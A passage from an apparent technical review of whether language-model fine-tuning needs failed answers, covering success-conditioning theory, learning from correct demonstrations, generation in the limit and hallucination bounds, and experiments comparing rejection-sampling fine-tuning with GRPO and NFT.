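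That is not optimal, but with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the old policy succeeded only 9.5% of the time, so one round of conditioning made success more than five times as likely. Russo's theorem and this criticism are therefore compatible, because the theorem guarantees an improvement and the criticism concerns the distance to the best policy. They are also consistent for text with a reliable verifier, which meets the requirement of a deterministic environment.

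Brandfonbrener and colleagues' other objection, that successful attempts may be extremely rare even in a deterministic environment, does carry over to text. In one of their examples, the probability of an attempt good enough to learn from is at most $10^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is at most one in ten billion. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps avoid this problem because they can learn from the good parts of failed attempts. In the paper's tests, these methods did better than both return conditioning and cloning the best attempts on most of the robot-control data sets. Return conditioning did well when the recorded behaviour was already good.

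Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, examined a different practice, relabelling. If an agent tries to reach one goal and ends up at another, relabelling treats the attempt as a success for the goal it reached, so failures become positive examples. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that the resulting update first averages the behaviour from all the goals, then reweights the average towards actions that suit each goal. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can lower performance by more than the reweighting raises it. In one example, performance fell by 13%, and in others it kept falling as the agent repeated the procedure.

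In practice, the harm depended on how unbalanced the data were. A correction that removes the averaging improved the median result by only 3% on standard goal-reaching tasks, but by 149% when the agent's actions were skewed towards some choices and by 62% when the goals were skewed.

Ordinary filtering doesn't have this problem. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the averaging disappears when there is one desired outcome and the agent collects all its data while pursuing it. Both conditions hold for each prompt when a language model trains on its correct answers to that prompt. The criticism would apply if a developer relabelled a wrong answer as the right answer to another question.

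### Repeated rounds and finite samples

If one round does little, a developer can repeat it. Russo left open whether repeated rounds reach the best policy, and noted that they might stall because nothing forces the policy to explore. Brun and Sun (2026) showed in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, with exact updates, repeated conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already took. If the starting policy never produces a step that every solution needs, more rounds will not introduce it.

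*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that reward-weighted regression has the same update rule and converges to the best policy. It also linked the improvement in each round to the variance of the action values. Its proof assumes that every reward is positive and that the policy can represent the exact update. Brun and Sun add explicit limits on the number of rounds.

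For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but it can be large when the actions are almost equally good. In the two-arm example, each exact round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495 ≈ 1.02, so the policy needs 110 rounds to choose that arm 90% of the time and 230 to choose it 99% of the time. For longer tasks that discount later rewards, the bound on the number of rounds grows like $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. Standard methods that estimate values need only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds for these tasks. Brun and Sun see some benefit in the slowness, since the policy changes gradually and keeps sampling every action that has some chance of success.

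A developer can also strengthen the conditioning without more rounds. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) multiplies the old policy's probabilities by a function of each action's advantage and raises that function to a power that the user can set at test time. If the function is the success rate, a power of 110 changes the two-arm policy as much as 110 rounds would.

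All these guarantees assume exact updates, and sampling error in a small data set can easily reverse an update as small as the one in the two-arm example. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 successes and fits them perfectly. On average, 505 of them would come from the better arm, with a standard deviation of about 16. In more than a third of such data sets, fewer than 500 come from the better arm, and the fitted policy is worse than the old one. Over many rounds these errors can accumulate until one arm, possibly the better one, disappears from the data. After that the policy always pulls the other arm, action-influence is zero, and further rounds change nothing. Brun and Sun leave open how many samples each round would need to prevent this.

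## What can be learned from correct answers alone

A developer who has only a book of worked solutions can't run the repeated rounds described in the previous section, because there is no verifier to check new answers. The book gives one correct answer and no wrong answers for each of its prompts, and the model has to answer prompts that aren't in it. Some theoretical results on this setting concern prompts with several correct answers, any of which is acceptable. In others, there are no prompts, and a learner must produce new valid strings of an unknown language.

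### A simple demonstrator or a simple notion of correctness

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats fine-tuning on demonstrations as a one-step problem. A demonstrator answers $m$ training prompts, always correctly in the simplest case. The learner then receives new prompts from the same source, and any correct answer counts as a success, even one the demonstrator would not have given.

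Learning anything about new prompts requires some assumption. The usual one is that the demonstrator is simple, meaning that its policy belongs to a known finite set $\Pi$. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, then works. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of the fitted policy is at most

$$\frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

The logarithm of $|\Pi|$ is roughly a count of parameters, since $N$ parameters of 32 bits each allow $2^{32N}$ settings.

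Joshi and colleagues instead assume that correctness is simple, meaning that the rule that decides which answers are correct belongs to a known finite set $\mathcal{R}$. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. For the prime-sum question, a rule only has to compare the final number with 77, whereas predicting whether a particular author will add the primes in order or in pairs requires knowing the author.

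When the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small set of possible rules for correctness is weaker than assuming a small set of possible policies. Any set of policies can be turned into a set of rules that is no larger, by counting an answer as correct if the policy would ever give it. But a small set of rules doesn't imply a small set of policies, because even a single rule that accepts both A and B is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators, who choose A over B at different rates.

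Maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. One rule accepts only 0 on every prompt, and the other accepts both answers. If the first rule is true, every demonstration is a 0. Suppose also that maximum likelihood chooses among all policies that are always correct under at least one of the rules. One of these policies answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 everywhere else, which the second rule accepts. It has the highest possible likelihood, because likelihood depends only on the training prompts. If there are enough possible prompts, this policy is wrong on almost all new ones.

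The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and is never wrong. A network trained on thousands of zeros would almost certainly learn to answer 0, so the example shows only that high likelihood does not by itself guarantee correct answers.

Joshi and colleagues also prove a failure that doesn't depend on a tie. They allow one policy per rule, which spreads its probability evenly over the answers the rule accepts. In one case with 20 possible answers, the true rule accepts 11 and a false rule accepts 10. The rules share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The false rule's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/10 and the true rule's policy gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood picks the false rule, however many demonstrations there are. The resulting policy is right one time in ten. A flexible network would avoid this failure too, by putting all its probability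 on the shared answer.

### Hedging between rules

The alternative learner of Joshi and colleagues never decides which rule is true. It keeps a weight for every rule and handles the demonstrations one at a time:

1. Every rule starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each prompt, the learner gives the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight.
3. It then sees the demonstration and drops every rule that rejects it.
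4. Among the remaining rules, it doubles the weight of those that reject the learner's own answer.

Suppose there are eight rules, and the learner answers the prime question with C because five of them accept C and only four accept A. The demonstration is A:

| Rules that accept | Number of rules | Total weight before | Total weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C but not A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
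| A but not C | 3 | 3 | 6 |

When the learner answers C and the demonstrator gives a different answer, the learner shifts weight towards rules that reject C, even though nobody tells it that C is wrong.

The total weight never grows. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so each update drops at least as much weight as it adds. The true rule is never dropped, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, so $M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$. Without the doubling in step 4, the learner would take a simple majority vote, and its mistakes could grow in proportion to $|\mathcal{R}|$.

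To answer new prompts, the learner picks a random point in its pass through the $m$ demonstrations and answers as it would have at that point. Its average error is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|/m$. With a million candidate rules, 400 demonstrations are enough for an average error of 5%, regardless of how many possible or correct answers each prompt has. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score by $\Delta$, the bound on the gap between learner and demonstrator gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta\log|\mathcal{R}|/m}$. Syed and Schapire's similar method from 2007 has the slower square-root rate even for perfect demonstrators.

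This result shows how much data is enough, but the algorithm is far from usable. The learner stores a weight for every rule, and a grader with only ten 32-bit parameters has $2^{320}$ possible settings. For a grader with a billion parameters, the bound guarantees an average error of 5% only with 640 billion demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

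Their most useful point for practice may be that log-loss rewards matching the demonstrator's whole distribution, which can be much harder than answering correctly. If every answer to every prompt is correct, for example, a learner needs no data to succeed at the task, but no amount of data lets it predict which answers a demonstrator would prefer on unseen prompts.

### Demonstrations, full sets and yes/no answers

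Since $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is infinite for an infinite set of rules, the bound above says nothing about such sets. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, published in November, study them under the condition that no prompt has more than $\ell$ correct answers. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A set of rules is PAC learnable if some finite number of examples guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hanneke and colleagues compare what a learner can do with three kinds of feedback on each training prompt:

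- the full set of correct answers
- a yes or no to one answer that the learner proposes
- a demonstration of the demonstrator's choosing

If the number of possible answers is finite, full sets and yes/no feedback make exactly the same sets of rules learnable. Demonstrations can be much weaker, even with only three possible answers. Suppose the true rule is one of these:

- Answer 1 is correct on every prompt, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the prompt.
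- Answers 2 and 3 are correct on every prompt, and 1 never is.

The first description covers many rules, since the choice between 2 and 3 can follow any pattern. The learner can find out which description holds from one full set or from one reply to the question "Is 1 correct?" After that, it will never be wrong if it always answers 1 in the first case or always answers 2 in the second.

A demonstrator who never shows answer 1 produces a sequence of 2s and 3s in both cases. Suppose the second description, in which only 2 and 3 are correct, holds with probability 1/3. Otherwise, answer 1 is correct for every prompt, and a coin flip for each prompt decides whether 2 or 3 is also correct. On any prompt outside the training data, each of the three answers is then wrong with probability 1/3. With a million possible prompts, a learner that has seen 1,000 demonstrations still has an expected error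 of 33%.

This is consistent with the bound from Joshi and colleagues. The coin flips produce $2^n$ different rules for $n$ prompts, so $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ is about $n$ and the bound is roughly as many demonstrations as there are prompts.

The example depends on where the positive examples come from. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model will sometimes try answer 1. If 1 is correct, it will appear among the successes, and if it never appears there after many tries, it is probably wrong. A developer with a verifier can therefore discard the failures and still solve this problem, but a developer with only a book of solutions can't.

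Hanneke and colleagues prove in general that a set of rules is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to $\ell+1$ of its rules are learnable from full sets. The intersections matter because a demonstrator may show only answers that several rules all accept, and the learner must then give answers that satisfy all of them. In the three-answer example, the answers that both kinds of rule accept form an arbitrary pattern of 2s and 3s, which no learner can predict.

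### The price when learning is possible

Even where demonstrations suffice, learning may take many of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that about $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ demonstrations are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the rules, and that some sets of rules require that many. The same sets of rules require only about $1/\varepsilon$ full sets.

Their construction is easiest to picture for $\ell=2$, with each prompt as a cell in a 100 × 100 grid. A coin flip for each cell decides whether the demonstrator shows answer 1 or answer 2, and the answer shown is always correct. The other answer is also correct, except that answer 1 is wrong on one hidden row wherever the demonstrator shows answer 2, and answer 2 is wrong on one hidden column wherever the demonstrator shows answer 1.

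A learner that always answers 1 is wrong on 0.5% of cells on average. The demonstrations contain no information about the hidden row and column, so the learner can improve only on cells it has seen. Halving the error requires seeing half the grid, which takes about 6,900 random demonstrations. With full sets, the first cell where only answer 2 is correct reveals the hidden row. The learner can then answer 2 on that row and 1 elsewhere, and can be wrong on at most one cell. Finding such a cell takes about 200 full sets on average. On an $n \times n$ grid, the number of demonstrations needed grows like $n^2$ and the number of full sets like $n$, while the error from always answering 1 shrinks like $1/n$. With $\ell$ answers, the grid has $\ell$ dimensions.

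The exponent describes the worst set of rules, for which a maths problem with thousands of acceptable solutions would require impractically many demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues note that other sets of the same complexity need only about $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations.

If even the best rule is sometimes wrong, a learner may be unable to identify it from correct answers alone, however many it sees. Suppose the correct answer depends on something the prompt doesn't mention, such as who is asking, and the demonstrations for one prompt are split evenly among answers 1, 2 and 3. Answers 1 and 2 might both be correct for two thirds of users, and only 3 for the rest. Answering 1 or 2 would then be right two thirds of the time, and answering 3 would be right one third of the time. But the demonstrations would look the same if 1 or 2 were instead the answer that is right for only one third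 of users. The learner can only guess among the three, so it is right 5/9 of the time on average.

### Giving more than one answer

A learner can avoid some of these choices if it may return several answers and the best one counts. Joshi and colleagues showed that with perfect demonstrators, $k$ answers reduce the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about $\log k$. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, published in September, found a larger benefit when the demonstrator makes mistakes. With $N$ candidate rules and no limit on how bad the demonstrator is, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is of order

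$$\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for one answer}, \qquad \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon\,\log k} \;\text{ for } k\ge 2 \text{ answers}$$

leaving out the terms for the probability of failure.

Most of the benefit of returning more than one answer comes from the second answer. Suppose only one of two answers is correct and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the demonstrator's accuracy with a single answer, a learner must identify which answer is more common, and with so small a bias that takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. If the learner can return both answers, it always includes the correct one and needs no demonstrations.

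More answers help further, but with diminishing returns. Going from 2 answers to 32 divides the term in $\log N$ by five. Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter test, in which one policy has to match the demonstrator under every candidate rule at once. The $1/\varepsilon$ rate still holds under this test, but the extra gain from larger $k$ can disappear.

These results compare the best of the learner's answers with the demonstrator's only answer, so the benefit is real only if a user or a program can pick out the best one. The learner also chooses its answers jointly to cover different possibilities, whereas repeated samples from a fine-tuned model may be very similar. A later section reports measurements of this similarity.

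### Identifying a language and generating from it

The oldest results on learning from positive examples come from the study of grammar. Gold (1967) considered the claim that infants learn language from correct sentences alone. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls this claim contentious, citing arguments for it by Marcus (1993) and evidence from Chouinard and Clark (2003) that parents do supply negative examples.

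In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a list the learner knows and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if its guesses are always right from some point on.

A small example shows why learning from correct examples alone is hard. Let the strings be the positive integers, and let the list of possible languages contain "all numbers" and, for every $n$, "all numbers except $n$". If the true language is "all numbers", a successful learner must settle on that guess after finitely many examples, when some number, say 1,000, hasn't appeared. But the same examples could have come from "all numbers except 1,000", and then no later example would contradict the guess. A learner that instead keeps guessing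 that some number is missing will never get "all numbers" right.

In 1980, Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages can be learned from correct examples alone. Each language on the list must contain a finite set of strings that rules out every smaller language on the list that is inside it. If a list includes "all numbers" and also "all numbers except $n$" for every $n$, then "all numbers" has no such set, because any finite set of numbers leaves out some $n$ and so also belongs to "all numbers except $n$". Most interesting lists fail the condition for a similar reason.

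In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's goal from naming the language to producing, from some point on, only valid strings that haven't appeared among the examples. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Their algorithm considers a growing initial part of the list and discards any language that is missing one of the examples seen so far. Of the rest, it keeps each language that is a subset of every remaining language before it, checking this on larger and larger finite sets of strings. The languages it keeps form a chain of smaller and smaller languages, which the true language eventually joins permanently. The algorithm generates from the last language in the chain. Once the true language has joined permanently, the last language is either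 the true one or a subset of it, so everything the algorithm generates is valid.

In the number example, if 1 to 6 have appeared and 7 hasn't, the algorithm will eventually generate from "all numbers except 7". This set is exactly right if 7 is the missing number, and otherwise it leaves out only one valid answer.

The guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) notes that the time of the last mistake can depend on both the true language and the order of the examples. If the missing number is a million, the learner can still make a mistake around the millionth step, and it can never tell whether it has made its last mistake. Another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of examples needed can be infeasibly large even for regular languages,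 one of the simplest classes of languages in computer science.

### Hallucination and breadth

The algorithm avoids invalid strings by narrowing the range of its output. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether this narrowing is necessary. They define a generator as hallucinating if it can output an invalid string, and as having breadth if it can output every valid string not yet seen. They proved that for any list that fails Angluin's condition, no generator in a very broad class can eventually have breadth without hallucinating. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time.

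The proof shows where negative examples come in:

1. Suppose a generator could eventually output all the unseen valid strings and nothing else.
2. For a system that writes token by token, a program can compute whether a given string is among its possible outputs.
3. This check would sort all strings into valid and invalid ones, and so provide the negative examples that the data lacked.
4. Gold had shown that positive and negative examples together identify any language on a countable list.
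5. The generator would therefore make the list identifiable from positive examples, which contradicts Angluin's result.

The same reasoning explains why real negative examples remove the trade-off. If the learner also sees strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve breadth without hallucination for every countable list, and its chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of random labelled examples. In the number example, one negative is enough, because the learner can assume that all numbers are valid until it sees 1,000 labelled as invalid.

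Kalavasis and colleagues tried weakening the requirement, for instance by letting the generator miss finitely many valid strings, but this didn't help generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Later work by the same group and by Charikar and Pabbaraju used a variant of Angluin's condition to extend the main result beyond token-by-token systems.

*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) replaces the demanding standard of full breadth with a measure of how much of the language an algorithm can generate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that the best possible guarantee for a countable list is half of the language, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings. The limit is a half because the algorithm may not repeat examples, and the adversary's examples can use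 up the other half. So without any negative examples, a generator can stop making mistakes and still cover a large part of the language.

Panigrahi and colleagues then allow the algorithm to keep making mistakes forever, at a limited hallucination rate. For every rate $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate from if a fraction $\beta$ of its outputs may be wrong, but not if the fraction must be smaller. For one collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. They also find collections for every combination of hallucination rate and achievable breadth up to one half.

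All of these collections are uncountable, because for countable ones an algorithm can reach the best breadth with finitely many mistakes. There are only countably many computer programs, so an uncountable collection includes languages whose valid strings no program can recognise. Any task with a working verifier falls outside this hierarchy, so the results are weak evidence about how often a real model has to hallucinate.

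### What carries over to a pretrained model

*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes generation in the limit as a basic, assumption-free perspective that doesn't depend on a model's architecture. The lack of assumptions makes positive results strong, because they hold against any adversary. Negative results are weaker because they show only that the learner fails for some language or demonstrator, and real authors don't choose their solutions to hide information.

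A pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, which in Joshi and colleagues' terms may already have ruled out most candidate rules. If only 1,000 plausible rules were left, their hedging learner would make at most nine mistakes. Neither they nor Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, who study the same problem with prompts arriving one at a time in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), have a theory of this effect. Pour and colleagues list implicit prior knowledge among the things their framework leaves out.

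In pretraining, every document is a positive example of text that people write, but many documents contain wrong answers, and some contain corrections. A pretrained model has probably learned something about common mistakes before fine-tuning begins, even if the fine-tuning data contains none.

The definitions of hallucination and breadth also fit language models badly. A standard model gives every string a probability above zero, so strictly speaking it always has full breadth and always hallucinates. What matters in practice is how much probability goes to invalid strings. A result by Kalai and Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise, is closer to that question:

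$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen only once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A calibrated model is one whose stated probabilities match the true frequencies. If 20% of the facts in a large training set appear only once, a well-calibrated model will hallucinate at a rate of about 20% or more, under the theorem's assumptions about the data. A model that gives up some calibration can hallucinate less.

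The limits from indistinguishable data do apply to pretrained models of any size. If two situations produce the same demonstrations, as in the three-answer example, a model fine-tuned on them will behave the same way in both. Its prior knowledge may favour the right situation, but if it favours the wrong one, more demonstrations of the same kind won't correct it, while one reply to the right yes/no question would. Whether a few well-chosen wrong answers have a similarly large effect on real models is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

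## Experiments comparing success-only training with training that also uses failures

A developer who has a verifier and a model to sample from gets failures at no extra cost, so whether to discard them is a question for experiments. The published results vary widely. Leaving failures out cost 1.4 points of accuracy against GRPO in one comparison and 10.9 in another. But most of these experiments change several things at once, because GRPO usually differs from rejection-sampling fine-tuning in four ways:

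- It draws fresh samples from the current model throughout training.
- It learns nothing from prompts whose samples are all right or all wrong.
- It gives hard prompts a larger share of the update.
- It explicitly lowers the probability of wrong answers.

Only the last of these requires training on failures.

### Small gaps with fresh samples

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew problems from a set of about 860,000 maths questions. In each iteration they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems from the current model, then updated it. One method, RAFT, trained only on the correct answers. A variant, RAFT++, also corrected for how much the model had changed since it produced the samples, and stopped raising a token's probability once that probability had grown too much.

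The competing methods all use failures. Besides GRPO, they include Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the baseline, and repeated rounds of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the better one's probability relative to the worse one's. The scores are average accuracies on three maths benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem:

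| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | no | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| RAFT++ | no | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.2 | – |
| REINFORCE | yes | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| PPO | yes | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | yes | 53.9 | 29.4 |

RAFT++ scored 1.4 points below GRPO on Qwen and 1.9 points below it on LLaMA, but slightly above PPO on both. On Qwen, the changes that turn RAFT into RAFT++ added 2.6 points, more than the remaining gap to GRPO.

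RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed down and was overtaken. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the policy's entropy falling much faster under RAFT++. A model with low entropy tries fewer different solutions, so it finds fewer new successes to learn from. They tested this on LLaMA by letting RAFT++ raise token probabilities further in each iteration, which kept entropy more stable. The modified version did better late in training, without using any failures. Training on failures may therefore help partly by keeping the model's solutions varied, which developers can also do in other ways.

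In the same paper, an ablation on LLaMA examines why GRPO beat REINFORCE. This version of REINFORCE rewards correct answers with +1 and wrong ones with −1, with no baseline. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, it lowers the probability of each at full weight and has no correct answer to make more likely. GRPO ignores such prompts. Removing them from REINFORCE raised the training reward more than any other single change, while removing prompts with only correct answers did little. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, also added little.

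This could explain why REINFORCE did so badly on LLaMA in particular. If the training problems were as hard for the models as the benchmarks, at least 55% of LLaMA's groups of four answers would contain no correct answer at the start of training, compared with at least 34% of Qwen's.

But the ablation doesn't explain GRPO's lead over RAFT, which also discards prompts with no correct answer. In the same ablation, Xiong and colleagues also found that subtracting each group's mean reward did not improve the reward. This is puzzling, because the subtraction gives groups with only wrong answers an advantage of zero, so it should help about as much as removing them.

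Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, came closer to changing only the use of failures. Their success-only baseline is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with new samples in every iteration. Their own method, Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), adds a loss on the wrong answers. It starts from the fact that a policy with pass rate $p$ is a mixture of its behaviour given success and its behaviour given failure:

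$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi^{+} + (1-p)\,\pi^{-}$$

For answer C in the prime-sum example, this gives 0.60 = 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8. Since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is known and the samples give an estimate of $p$, any candidate for $\pi^{+}$ implies a candidate for $\pi^{-}$. NFT fits the implied $\pi^{-}$ to the wrong answers, which also trains $\pi^{+}$. With a suitable weight on each prompt, NFT's gradient on fresh samples is identical to GRPO's.

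Chen and colleagues trained all methods on the same 17,000 or so maths problems, with the same infrastructure and general settings, for about 5,000 updates. The averages over six benchmarks were:

| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | no | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | yes | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | yes | 51.2 | 59.9 |
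| NFT | yes | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Adding the loss on failures improved the smaller model by 3.4 points and the larger one by 6.4. Success-only training achieved 83% and 78% of NFT's total improvement, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more in larger models, but the two models also differ in how much mathematics they had seen, since only the smaller one is a specialised maths model. Over 40% of the smaller model's 3.4-point gain comes from one 40-question competition.

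### A large gap with 100 problems

Chaudhry's October 2026 comparison used far less data. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base by changing only a small set of added parameters. In each problem, the model must apply several steps to a range of integers to get one number. One hard problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and find the median, which is 652.

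Training used three sets of problems. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set had 100 problems split about equally among easy, medium and hard, where hard means at most one success in eight. The curated set kept the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved between one and seven times out of eight, because GRPO learns only from groups with both successes and failures.

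For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per problem from the base model in a single round and trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO sampled eight answers to each of eight problems at each of its 300 steps and used each answer once. On the easy and mixed sets, each method therefore had 19,200 samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning had the advantage of a 27-run search over learning rates and numbers of passes, while GRPO used one existing recipe without tuning.

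The scores are accuracies on 300 new problems, averaged over three training runs, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. The base model scored 67.3.

| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| Curated, three rounds of sampling | 70.1 | 77.8 | 7.7 |

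Chaudhry registered the single-round comparison on the curated set before training and added the others after seeing test results. In all three single-round comparisons, the supervised method barely changed the base model's accuracy, so the gap between it and GRPO is about as large as GRPO's gain over the base model.

GRPO improved accuracy mostly on hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, and the models trained once on filtered samples solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. The GRPO models solved 40.7% when trained on easy problems, 52.7% when trained on curated ones and 58.0% when trained on mixed ones. On easy test problems, where the base model already scored 92.0%, all the methods scored between 92% and 97%.

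The GRPO models also wrote longer answers, and about 8% of their test answers after mixed or curated training ran into the token limit and counted as failures. These cutoffs don't explain GRPO's lead, since they lowered GRPO's scores. Even if every cut-off answer from the supervised models is counted as right and every one from the GRPO models as wrong, GRPO still leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points. When Chaudhry doubled the limit at test time, the lead on the curated set grew to 15.0 points. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers, too many to support a conclusion.

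Two control runs on the mixed set confirm that GRPO needed correctness information. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and was 63.7% with a reward only for finishing and stating a final answer. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, however, this format-only control scored 60.3%, compared with 42.5% for the base model and 51.2% to 54.4% for the models trained once on filtered successes. Much of what those models learned from correct answers could therefore have been formatting.

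### Why the gaps differ

Chaudhry expected that training on the curated problems would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but the supervised model scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set. Given the variation between machines, such a small difference is weak evidence of harm, but it counts against the idea that GRPO's advantage comes only from choosing informative problems. A fixed selection also can't adapt as the model improves. On the mixed set, the share of GRPO groups with eight identical outcomes rose from 26–29% at the start to 61–70% at the end.

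Fresh sampling explains some of the gap. Three rounds of sampling and training recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%, although the three-round run also used more samples and took more update steps. Xiong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues drew new samples in every iteration, so their success-only baselines had much more of this benefit. Those baselines also used thousands of different problems, while the supervised runs with 100 problems trained on the same answers four or eight times.

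Differences in sample numbers and learning rates probably don't explain the gaps between the methods. Both differed on the curated set, but on the easy and mixed sets the methods used the same number of samples, and the search found the same learning rate that GRPO used. The gaps on those sets were still 8.4 and 9.2 points.

The choice of test also makes some success-only results look better than others. RAFT++ achieved 95% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Chaudhry's mixed set achieved 20%. But the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3 on MATH-500 in Xiong and colleagues' tests and 69.0 in Chen and colleagues' tests. After GRPO, the scores were almost the same, at 81.6 and 80.4. Different prompting or sampling could therefore have produced about two thirds of the 40-point improvement in the first test without any training. If that part comes mostly from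 fixing formatting and careless slips, correct examples can teach it easily, and the remaining third is a better test of whether failures help. A gap of one or two points is a larger share of that smaller improvement.

### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

Filtering also gives the model little practice on hard problems, which supplied only 7% of the kept answers in Chaudhry's mixed set. *DART-Math* (2024) found the same bias in an earlier set of synthetic solutions, which other researchers had made by rejection sampling from the MATH training problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original collection, but more than half of them had no solution in the synthetic set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the answers. Too few attempts probably caused this, because with enough samples the models tested in *DART-Math* reached the right final answer on more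 than 99% of a set of MATH test problems.

One remedy is to sample more often from hard prompts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme with two attempts per problem in the first round, ten in the second and 100 in the third, with each round concentrating on harder problems. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 2% chance of being solved at least once in the first round and a 68% chance by the end of the third. Training directly on the resulting data brought only marginal gains. Merging it with dialogue data gave better results, but these don't show how much the extra sampling helped.

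Weighting takes less compute, provided each hard prompt has at least one success. Chen and colleagues compared equal weights on every answer with two schemes that favour hard prompts, multiplying each answer's weight by $1-p$ or by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. The number of successes is proportional to $p$, so a prompt's successes have a total weight proportional to $p(1-p)$ in the first scheme and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in the second. In both schemes, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 therefore gets the same total weight as one with a pass rate of 0.9. The two schemes performed similarly, and both did better than equal weights. The weighting of prompts also had a large effect in the MaxRL experiments described earlier.

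Chaudhry lists the lack of any such balancing as a possible weakness of the supervised method. But this can't fully explain GRPO's lead. When both methods trained on the easy set, which contained no hard problems, GRPO still led by 8.4 points and improved on hard test problems.

### Attempts to isolate the negative gradient

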